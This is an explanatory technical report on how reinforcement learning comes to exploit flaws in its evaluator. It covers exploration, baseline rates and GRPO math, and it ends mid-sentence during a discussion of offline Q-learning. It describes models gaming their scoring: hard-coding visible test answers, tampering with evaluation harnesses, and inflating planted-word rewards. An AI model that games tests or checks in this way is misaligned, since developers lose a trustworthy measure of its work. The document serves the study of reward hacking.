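# How exploration and self-chosen inputs lead reinforcement learning to exploit its evaluator

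## What does a learner choose in reinforcement learning that it does not choose in supervised learning?

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by scoring what it does. The model produces an output, such as a move in a game, a motor command or an answer to a question. A procedure gives that output a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Supervised learning instead trains a model to reproduce the correct outputs that people have collected for a set of inputs. Developers of large language models use both. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the training text, which is expert-annotated pairs of prompt and response in supervised fine-tuning and the model's own generations in reinforcement learning.

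A reinforcement learner chooses the points at which it receives a score, whereas a supervised learner gets its data points from a fixed distribution. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate the difference with a person looking for mobile-phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is where the person is standing, but not where it is best or even which way to walk, so the person has to move around and compare. In a supervised version of the task, the person would be given a list of places with good reception.

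Here, "picks" and "chooses" mean only that the material that gets scored depends on the model's current parameters, not that the model intends anything. A change in the model therefore also changes what it learns from.

### A model that writes code

Suppose a language model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A computer then runs the function against five tests, each consisting of a list and its median.

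The model is called the *policy*, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes program $y$ when given problem $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A *rollout* is one complete program, sampled and scored. *Exploration* means trying programs that the policy currently gives low probability. Sampling at random, instead of always taking the most likely program, produces some exploration. The test suite is the *evaluator*, and the number it gives is the *proxy score*. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual scoring, in which a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A softer variant gives the fraction of tests passed. The *true score* is the score the designers would give if they judged correctly.

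A program's proxy score can easily differ from its true score. If all five lists have an odd number of entries, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes every test, though it gives wrong answers for lists of even length. A lookup table of the five lists and their medians also passes. A correct program may fail because it returns 3.0 where the test expects the text "3".

Real test suites have the same problem. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns programmers' changes to public code repositories into training tasks. The team keeps a test suite only if it fails on the code before the human fix and passes on the code after it. That check still lets through suites that test something other than what the instructions ask for, and the team found some with a typo hard-coded as the expected output.

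### The two gradients

Both kinds of training change $\theta$ in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises some average fastest. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write out both gradients. With the signs arranged so that both point uphill, the supervised one is

$$g_{\text{sup}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

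and the reinforcement learning one is

$$g_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever its subscript lists. The dataset $D$ holds pairs of a problem $x$ and a reference program $y^*$ in the first formula, and only problems in the second. Moving the parameters a small step along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable given $x$. The proxy score is $\hat r(x,y)$.

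Supervised learning raises the probability of programs that somebody wrote before training began, while reinforcement learning does the same for programs that the policy has just produced, in proportion to their scores. With pass/fail scoring, failures contribute nothing, so the update is a supervised step on the programs that passed. (Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, which makes the update lower the probability of failures. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a teaching text, shows that this leaves the gradient unchanged on average.) *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) generalises this view and treats the training data as a second thing that the algorithm optimises, alongside the policy.

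The average in the second formula is over a distribution that depends on $\theta$, so each update to $\theta$ changes that distribution, whereas a supervised dataset keeps the same entries. This is why OpenAI's sample code collects a batch of episodes with the latest policy and takes one gradient step before starting a new batch. If the policy writes the odd-lengths-only median program once in a hundred attempts, and an update raises that to twice in a hundred, the next batch of a thousand rollouts will contain about twenty copies of the program, up from about ten.

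The second formula also contains no gradient of $\hat r$ and uses only the value of the score. The update therefore contains no information about how the test suite would have scored a program that the policy did not write.

### Choosing the output and choosing the situation

In the example so far the policy determines only $y$. The problems still come from a list that people drew up. That is accurate for a model that writes its program in one go, but a coding agent works in many steps. It opens files, runs commands, edits and tests, and what it has in front of it at each step depends on what it did earlier. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is

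$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)\,P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ is the action, and $P$ describes how the environment responds. The designers control the starting situation $x_0$ and the environment $P$, and $\theta$ appears in neither. Yet every situation after the first depends on $\theta$ by way of the actions that led there.

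The lookup table shows why this second kind of choice deserves separate treatment. A model that writes its program in one go, without having seen the tests, would have to guess all five lists, which is almost impossible. Once an agent has opened the test file, the lists are part of its situation and the table is easy to write. The final program is the same in both cases, but a small change in one early action (opening one more file) made it probable. This fits a remark on Tel Aviv University's lecture slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* that a small local change in the policy can cause a huge change in the return, the total reward of an episode.

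The Qwen Team removed later commits from the repositories in its training tasks, since they could reveal the fix, and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed how a model called Qwen-Turbo approached the tasks. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of rollouts overall. It retrieved an artifact of the solution in 4.32% of rollouts, and passed in 72.34% of those. It passed in only 41.47% of the rollouts where it tampered with the evaluation harness, and in 51.62% of those where it overfit to visible tests.

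These correlations are weak, and they do not show that retrieval caused the extra passes. An agent may well tamper mostly on tasks that it is failing anyway. The team draws a more useful distinction from them, between leaks that designers can remove from the starting environment before training and some shortcuts that arise from how the agent gathers information. Hardening $x_0$ alone cannot remove all of those shortcuts.

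### Which errors of the evaluator matter

*Evaluator error* is the proxy score minus the true score for a given situation and output:

$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y).$$

In the median example, $e$ is +1 for the odd-lengths program and the lookup table, −1 for the correct program that returns 3.0, and 0 for every program the tests score correctly. An *exploit* is an output that scores well because its error is positive.

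In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised the same idea as a corruption function that depends on the state of the environment. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. In their schematic version, the observed and true rewards agree along most of the course, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. They considered assuming that the error is always small, but pointed out that all their examples violate this assumption. This kind of error also does not average out like noise, because rerunning the five median tests gives the same wrong pass every time.

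Writing the proxy score as $r^* + e$ splits the reinforcement learning gradient into the gradient that the designers would want and a remainder. For a single problem $x$ the remainder is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; e(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Each evaluator error counts in proportion to the probability that the policy produces the misjudged output. A program that the policy never writes adds nothing to the sum, however badly the tests would misjudge it. A poor evaluator can therefore look good when the policy rarely produces the outputs it misjudges. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits, because designers pick proxies that seem right for the behaviour they have in mind. The correlation may fail once the policy visits other states and actions.

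How long do errors on rare outputs stay harmless? Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a bound for a simplified setting with one input, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients. Let $Z$ be the set of outputs on which proxy and true reward differ, and compare a policy trained on one reward with a policy trained on the other. Up to training time $T$, no event differs in probability between the two by more than $\epsilon$, provided that the starting policy gives $Z$ a probability of at most

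$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in size and $B$ is the largest length of an output's feature vector.

Because of the exponential, the largest starting probability that the condition allows for the erroneous outputs shrinks quickly as $T$ grows. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about nine in ten million for $T = 1$ and about four in a hundred billion for $T = 2$. The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary, so real policies may stay safe for much longer than it guarantees. Still, the guarantee lasts for a limited time and depends on the *baseline rate*, the probability that the policy produces a given exploit before reinforcement learning begins, which this report's later experiments measure.

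Among the outputs a policy produces, selection by proxy score favours those that the proxy scores too high. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, 200 of them correct, and the tests pass 95% of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 190 correct programs and 40 wrong ones pass. The wrong programs that pass are 4% of everything the policy wrote but 17% of what passed. If the problem is harder and only 20 of the 1,000 programs are correct, tests with the same error rates pass 19 correct programs and 49 wrong ones, so 72% of the programs that the update reinforces are exploits.

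Negative errors, where the evaluator scores a program too low, disappear from the selected set because a correct program that is marked as failing gets no reward. Mostly this makes the policy lose good programs it would otherwise have kept. But Shang and colleagues prove that some negative errors speed up training, because a score of zero for a mediocre program can stop the policy from settling on it.

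### Reaching an error by small steps

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy and a true reward function hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. A proxy has to meet demanding standards to avoid this. But the definition covers all possible policies, whether or not training would reach the bad one from an ordinary starting model. There is reason to doubt that it would, because each update is small and contains no information about where the evaluator's flaws lie.

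The thesis to test is that reinforcement learning can find flaws in its evaluator because sampling supplies the candidates. When a rollout happens to exploit a flaw, it scores high, and the update makes that output a little more likely. If so, whether the policy learns an exploit should depend heavily on how often it stumbles on it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a block-stacking task that at least fits this pattern. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which is much easier than stacking and so presumably something random variation hits sooner. *Specification gaming* also warns that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, which is a stronger claim than that agents find easy exploits like the flip.

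Trainers have several ways to change which candidates appear. An *entropy bonus* is an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Trainers often subtract a multiple of it from the score to keep the policy close to that model. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so any exploit it returns is one that the unmodified model could already produce.

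## How does one lucky sample become the policy's usual behaviour?

The policy has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, then at least one of $N$ rollouts contains it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.16\%$ and 128 rollouts per training step, the chance of at least one copy in a step is about 18%. The first copy then appears after five or six steps on average, and the chance of seeing none in 100 steps is about one in a billion. If $p$ were one in a million, a copy would appear about once in 7,800 steps.

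When $p = 0$, training has no effect, however long it runs. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) notes that if neither the model nor its engineers can generate a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm helps. In that paper's setting, an answer is correct if the checker labels it correct, so the same limit applies to exploits.

### What one success is worth

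How much a single copy matters depends on how the algorithm turns scores into weights. The plain gradient weights each rollout by its score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models on tasks with automatic checkers, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and weights each one by its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's proxy score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. With pass/fail scoring and $k$ passes, $\mu = k/G$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Substituting gives

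$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

A lone success in a group of $G$ samples therefore gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. If half the group passes, each passing sample gets an advantage of only 1.

Suppose that only one of 16 sampled programs passes the tests, and it is the earlier median program that works only for odd-length lists. Its advantage is 3.9. If eight correct programs also pass, all nine get an advantage of 0.88. The formula uses only the scores, so an exploit that passes gets the same advantage a correct program would have got in its place.

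A group whose scores are all equal gives no update, because every $r_i - \mu$ is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens from the solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems give no update. If the policy can pass a problem only through an exploit with $p = 0.16\%$, about 97% of groups of 16 give no update.

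Bay and Yearick also show that the whole GRPO update for one group, before clipping and any KL penalty, equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the passing and the failing rollouts. The update moves the policy from the failures towards the passes, and $\sigma$ sets how hard it pushes. For a lone success the push is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. When $Gp$ is much smaller than 1, a group contains such a success with probability of about $Gp$, so the average push per step is about

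$$Gp\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1}.$$

Four times as many rollouts per group therefore give about twice the push.

Some trainers leave out the division by $\sigma$, a variant called Dr. GRPO. The average push is then $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, which barely depends on group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8, and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

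### How long the climb takes

A one-parameter policy can show how the wait grows as the exploit gets rarer. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the exploit, so that its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. The exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. We treat training as continuous, measure time $t$ as steps times learning rate, and follow the average update.

The plain gradient of the expected score is $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ rises at that rate. Then $dp/dt = p^2(1-p)^2$, or roughly $p^2$ while $p$ is small. Integrating from the baseline rate $p_0$ gives

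$$t \approx \frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p},$$

so the wait grows as $1/p_0$. Half the baseline rate means twice the wait.

With group normalisation and very large groups, the average push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Now $dp/dt \approx p^{3/2}$, and the wait is about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$.

The natural gradient measures step size by the change in the output distribution instead of the change in the parameters. In this toy example, it divides the plain gradient, $p(1-p)$, by $p(1-p)$, which leaves 1. The log-odds therefore rise at a constant rate, $p$ grows exponentially, and the wait is about $\log(1/p_0)$. Davis and Recht reach the same three cases by working out what each rule maximises. The plain gradient maximises the success probability $p$, and GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, it would roughly maximise the log-odds, as the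 natural gradient does here.

These are the exact times for the toy to go from $p_0$ to 50%:

| Baseline rate | Plain gradient | Group normalisation, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |

It is the growth down each column that matters, since trainers would choose a different learning rate for each rule.

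The middle column understates the wait under group normalisation when the exploit is rare, because its $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ law holds only once the exploit appears about once per group. While $Gp$ is small, the push is $p\sqrt{G-1}$, which is proportional to $p$ again, so the wait grows as $1/p_0$ and is only shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{G-1}$. In groups of 16, an exploit that starts at 0.1% needs roughly 270 units instead of 63.

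The last column also leaves out how much sampling is needed, because it counts only updates. Davis and Recht describe a method that follows the gradient of $\log p$ exactly, and in the toy example its wait is also of order $\log(1/p_0)$ updates. Before each update, it samples until it has collected a fixed number of successes. When the policy samples the exploit 0.1% of the time, one success takes 1,000 rollouts on average.

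Under all three rules, an exploit's frequency grows slowly at first and then quickly. With the plain gradient, going from 1% to 2% takes about 51 units of time, while going from 25% to 50% takes about 5. A graph of the frequency can therefore look flat for most of a run and then rise sharply, even though neither the evaluator nor the algorithm has changed.

A simulation by Bay and Yearick bears out the effect of the division. They gave 6,000 one-parameter policies starting success rates from the mathematics data and trained them for 150 steps in groups of 8. The quarter with the lowest starting rates reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation checks the algebra under random sampling, but it still uses the toy model, not a language model.

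### What the toy leaves out

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an exploit on one problem changes its probability on others. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. In one of their two environments, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program that passes only those gets full reward. Wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, and programs that plainly hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. A plausible reason is that hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, whereas the lucky wrong programs all have different errors.

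The toy model also follows the average update, so it leaves out chance. When an exploit turns up once in five steps, the timing of the first few copies and the other samples in their groups depend on chance. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which half the rollouts exploit the loophole. They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times, and the median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 24% on average. In some cases, the policy with the higher initial exploit rate reached onset much later.

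Real training adds clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and often a KL penalty. Most importantly, the toy example has no correct answers that could earn the reward instead.

### An experiment with a planted word

In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect, which offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, measured how the baseline rate affects takeover. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. (Batch size in the company's configuration files counts rollouts, according to Prime Intellect's documentation.) The score was

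$$(1-w)\cdot\text{visible}+w\cdot\text{hidden},$$

where the visible part measured the task in the prompt and the hidden part was 1 if the response contained a particular word. The prompt did not ask for the word or mention the reward for it.

The rarity test used a prompt for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints. Each word had a separate run.

| Rewarded word | Baseline rate | Steps until half the responses contain it |
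|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

In the table, each halving of the baseline rate adds about three steps from "whisper" down to "midnight", and about 25 from "midnight" down to "Tuesday". The post concludes that each doubling saves three to five steps when the baseline rate is above about 1%, and that the relation flattens below that, but the table does not show a flattening. Only "ocean" and "copper" take similar numbers of steps, and the difference between their baseline rates may not be real.

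The low rates are rough estimates. The post does not give the sample size, but all six percentages match whole numbers of hits in 640 samples, which suggests that the lowest three represent 3, 2 and 1 hits. If that is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.9% for "Tuesday" and from 0.1% to 1.4% for "ocean". The order of the rarest three words could easily be wrong, and their rates are too imprecise to fit a scaling law to.

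The post attributes the long delays at low rates to an early search phase. If "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, finding the first copy should have taken only five or six steps on average. Most of the delay would then come from slowly amplifying a handful of copies, as in the toy. If the true rate was nearer the bottom of its interval, the post's explanation could be right, since at 0.01% the first copy takes about 78 steps to appear.

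It is also unclear which of the toy's laws applies, because the post doesn't state the group size or the advantage rule. Prime Intellect's documentation page for its training software, *bring your own algorithms*, gives the default advantage as the score minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation. If the experiment used this default, the lone-success advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ does not describe it, and the plain gradient's $1/p_0$ is the better guide.

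Prime Intellect also tracked one takeover in which "silver" was the rewarded word. The word's frequency stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% within roughly 20 steps and kept climbing. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the frequency passing 50%. That peak follows from the frequency, because a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%.

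The updates changed more than the rewarded word. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect interprets this as the model moving to a more specific, adventure-like kind of story because weekdays do not fit a fairy tale. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects. An update makes the whole story more likely, including everything that happened to accompany the rewarded word, and a one-parameter model can't represent this.

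### Competition with the intended reward

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept "silver" as the rewarded word and varied the visible task. The prompts asked for short texts that satisfied up to nine mechanical checks, such as having exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses contain "silver" |
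|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the intended task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the model had already solved it, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect describes this as competition for a limited amount of training signal.

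Group normalisation would produce exactly this. If every response in a group gets the same visible score, all the variation in reward comes from the hidden word. If only one of the $G$ responses contains "silver", the standard deviation of the rewards is $w\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing by it cancels the weight $w$, so that response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ however small the hidden reward is. If the visible scores vary, they increase the standard deviation and the hidden word contributes less. With $G = 16$, $w = 0.1$ and visible scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word contributes about 0.5 to the advantage instead of 3.9. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division magnifies even very small differences between responses until they are of order one, and found that dropping the division helped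 when scores were dense and noisy.

But Prime Intellect's default has no such division, which makes the explanation less obvious. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so an improvable visible task adds its own push without reducing the average push towards "silver". The two rewards could still compete in other ways. For instance, optimisers such as Adam take relatively smaller steps along one reward's gradient when other large gradients affect the same parameters. Learning to satisfy the checks may also make "silver" less likely as a side effect.

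The evidence is also thin, because the post reports no repeated runs. In a different comparison, a run with no added system message took 64 steps, although its set-up looks the same as that of the 58-step run. The differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

How far this carries over to exploits that nobody planted depends on how the evaluator scores them. The hidden word earned a bonus on top of the response's score for the task. A learned reward model that overrates long or flattering answers works in much the same way, so once the policy solves the task, the bonus is all it has left to gain. A test suite instead gives a program that tricks the tests the same pass as a correct program. If every other program in the group is correct, all scores are equal and the exploit gains nothing. For pass/fail tests, then,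 only the half of Prime Intellect's finding about out-of-reach tasks should hold.

Deng and colleagues' runs fit this. Their loophole gave the same reward as a correct program, and the runs that started with the easiest problems reached onset earlier than many others. They suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, where correct programs are rare and compete only weakly with exploits the policy has already found. Orderings that they designed by hand and selected with a simulator delayed onset by 97% on average relative to four simpler orderings. The initial policy and the loophole were the same in all of them. (More rollouts per problem also brought onset forward in some runs.)

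Competition and baseline rates help explain two of Prime Intellect's other results that look odd at first. Forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the exploit spread more. The rule should have discouraged the word, but it also capped the visible score at a level the model soon reached. In the second result, the exploit took over at step 64 with no message, but at step 41 when the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours. A message permitting the model to optimise for any scoring pattern led to takeover at step 51. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the exploit took over at step 66 with no message and step 53 with the prohibition, but did not take over within 100 steps with the permission. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes the model more likely to write "silver", despite the "do not". Counting how often the untrained model writes "silver"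 under each message would be an easy way to test this.

### Is any exploit too rare to matter?

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to be learned, and that rarer ones just take longer. This is true with unlimited training, because any exploit with $p > 0$ eventually appears and, if nothing competes with it, the average update always favours it. But a real training run can end before a rare exploit is learned. The experiment also tested rates only down to one in 640, and it used the forest-story task, where the model had little else to improve at. The company itself says such conditions favour an exploit.

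Prime Intellect's runs had 12,800 rollouts each. An exploit with a baseline rate of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in such a run if its rate doesn't change. The runs of Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 rollouts, which raises the chance to 6%. Even an exploit that appears once is still far from becoming the policy's usual behaviour. If the time this takes grows as $1/p_0$, and "Tuesday" needed just over 100 steps from a rate of 0.16%, an exploit at one in a million would need more than 150,000 steps. At 128 rollouts per step, that is about 20 million rollouts, roughly as many as in all 325 of Deng and colleagues' runs combined. The extrapolation is crude because the rate for "Tuesday" is so uncertain, but it suggests that a rare exploit can be too slow to take over within a particular training budget.

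Sampling settings can also rule out some exploits. Deng and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each position keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. An exploit that needs a token outside that set has zero probability of being sampled in training, even if the model assigns it a nonzero probability.

Other considerations support Prime Intellect's warning. Designers care whether the policy finds any exploit, and a thousand different exploits with a probability of one in a million each add up to about one in a thousand. The probability $p$ also changes, because ordinary training on the intended task shifts the probabilities of everything else and may raise an exploit's rate long before the policy first produces it. Larger models can also produce exploits from the start that small ones would almost never write. However, *Investigating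 reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen 3 learned to hack only slowly in its reinforcement learning environments.

Anyone who relies on an exploit being rare has to measure how rare it is, and rare events are hard to measure. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried importance sampling, which estimates a rare event's probability by generating it more often under a different distribution and reweighting. Early in a training run, the estimates were not a good measure of how likely the exploit was, and some exploits were too rare to check the estimates against. Plain counting needs a lot of samples. If a developer draws 640 responses and finds no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.47%. Prime Intellect listed the word "ocean" at that rate, and it was in half of all stories by step 44.

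## Does training on a fixed dataset keep a model away from the evaluator's flaws?

A developer who cannot measure how rare an exploit is could avoid sampling new outputs during training. *Offline training* uses only data collected beforehand, so the evaluator never gets to reward exploits that the model finds by chance. But the model can still learn errors in the data, and some offline methods use the data to build a new evaluator, then train the policy to maximise its score.

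### Copied label errors

Suppose annotators write 1,000 median programs as training data, and 100 of them are the faulty program that works only for odd-length lists. Supervised learning will teach the model this mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes the faulty program, $\theta$ its log-odds as in the toy policy above, and $q$ the share of faulty programs in the data. Training raises the average log-probability of the annotators' programs, $q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $q-p$. In the toy reinforcement learning example, where the faulty program passes and everything else fails, the gradient was $p(1-p)$.

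| Current rate of the faulty program | Supervised gradient ($q$ = 10%) | Reinforcement learning gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.09 |
| 50% | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| 90% | −0.80 | +0.09 |

Supervised learning brings the rate to 10% from either side and holds it there. Reinforcement learning has no resting point below 100% in this example. (The toy exaggerates the difference, because correct programs would normally pass too and compete with the faulty one.)

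A copied error can still be severe if it is concentrated in one kind of problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 problems are about sensor readings, and 80 of the 100 faulty programs are answers to those. The model learns to write the faulty program for 80% of the sensor problems and about 2% of the others. If users always take its most likely program, they get the faulty one for every sensor problem. Always taking the most likely program would remove most random typos, because no single typo is the most likely answer.

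A model trained to imitate demonstrations also copies any deliberate cheating in them, but training doesn't reward it for finding further errors that the annotators never made. For this reason, FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, rates imitation as less risky than reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. It considers overfitting to the demonstrations the closest an imitator can come to reward hacking. Its ratings are subjective, and it adds that imitation is limited to roughly human performance.

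### An imitator still brings about its own situations

A model that steers a car influences its next inputs, as a coding agent does. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning on the situations an expert met and the actions they took. When the policy drives, small errors carry it to positions on the road that the expert never reached. Its training data has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error.

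*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this compounding error. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's rate of mistakes in the situations the expert encounters, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. The factor of $T^2$ arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can increase the loss at up to $T$ steps.

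They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. With an error rate of 0.1%, the example's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps. If someone corrected the previous item before every prediction, the learner would average only 0.1 mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, runs the policy, and asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached. It then adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over some of the driving, so that the dataset does not fill up with situations that only a very bad driver would meet.

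Suppose that one wrong action, if the expert takes over afterward, raises the total cost by at most $u$. DAgger then finds a policy whose excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy achieves over all the collected situations. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the excess grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears. The method also needs an expert who keeps answering throughout training, which is not always practical, as Jayaraman (2023) points out in the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*.

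DAgger's policy determines which situations the expert labels, much as a reinforcement learning policy determines what the tests score. If the expert gives bad advice near the kerb, the policy will copy it, and the advice may keep the car there. However, training rewards only agreement with the expert, and it rewards agreement with bad advice no more than agreement with good advice. So a learner can choose its own inputs without being drawn to the places where its evaluator is wrong.

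### Values for actions that nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a log of situations, actions and rewards and tries to find a better policy than the one that produced the log. Many methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For each logged step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they move $Q(s,a)$ towards

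$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The log contains $s'$, but it may not contain the action $a'$ that the maximum picks. In that case $Q(s',a')$ is a neural network's guess, based on whatever similar actions the log does contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

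Even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.5. The update passes this overestimate back to the preceding step, and the policy learns to take the overrated action.

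Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, one agent acted and learned from the data it collected, while a second agent learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial, although both used the same algorithm. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's were stable. In another experiment, an agent trained only on a million steps from an expert quickly learned to take actions that the expert would not have taken.

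The fixed dataset made things worse in these experiments. An online agent that overrates an action will try it, see a disappointing reward and lower its value estimate, $Q$, but an offline agent never gets that correction. Acting only corrects errors in $Q$, though, not errors in the reward itself. The boat that circles in the lagoon really does collect the points, so repeating the action doesn't lower its estimate.

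Fujimoto and colleagues responded by restricting the policy to actions similar to those in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead made the value estimates pessimistic. Their method chooses $Q$ to minimise

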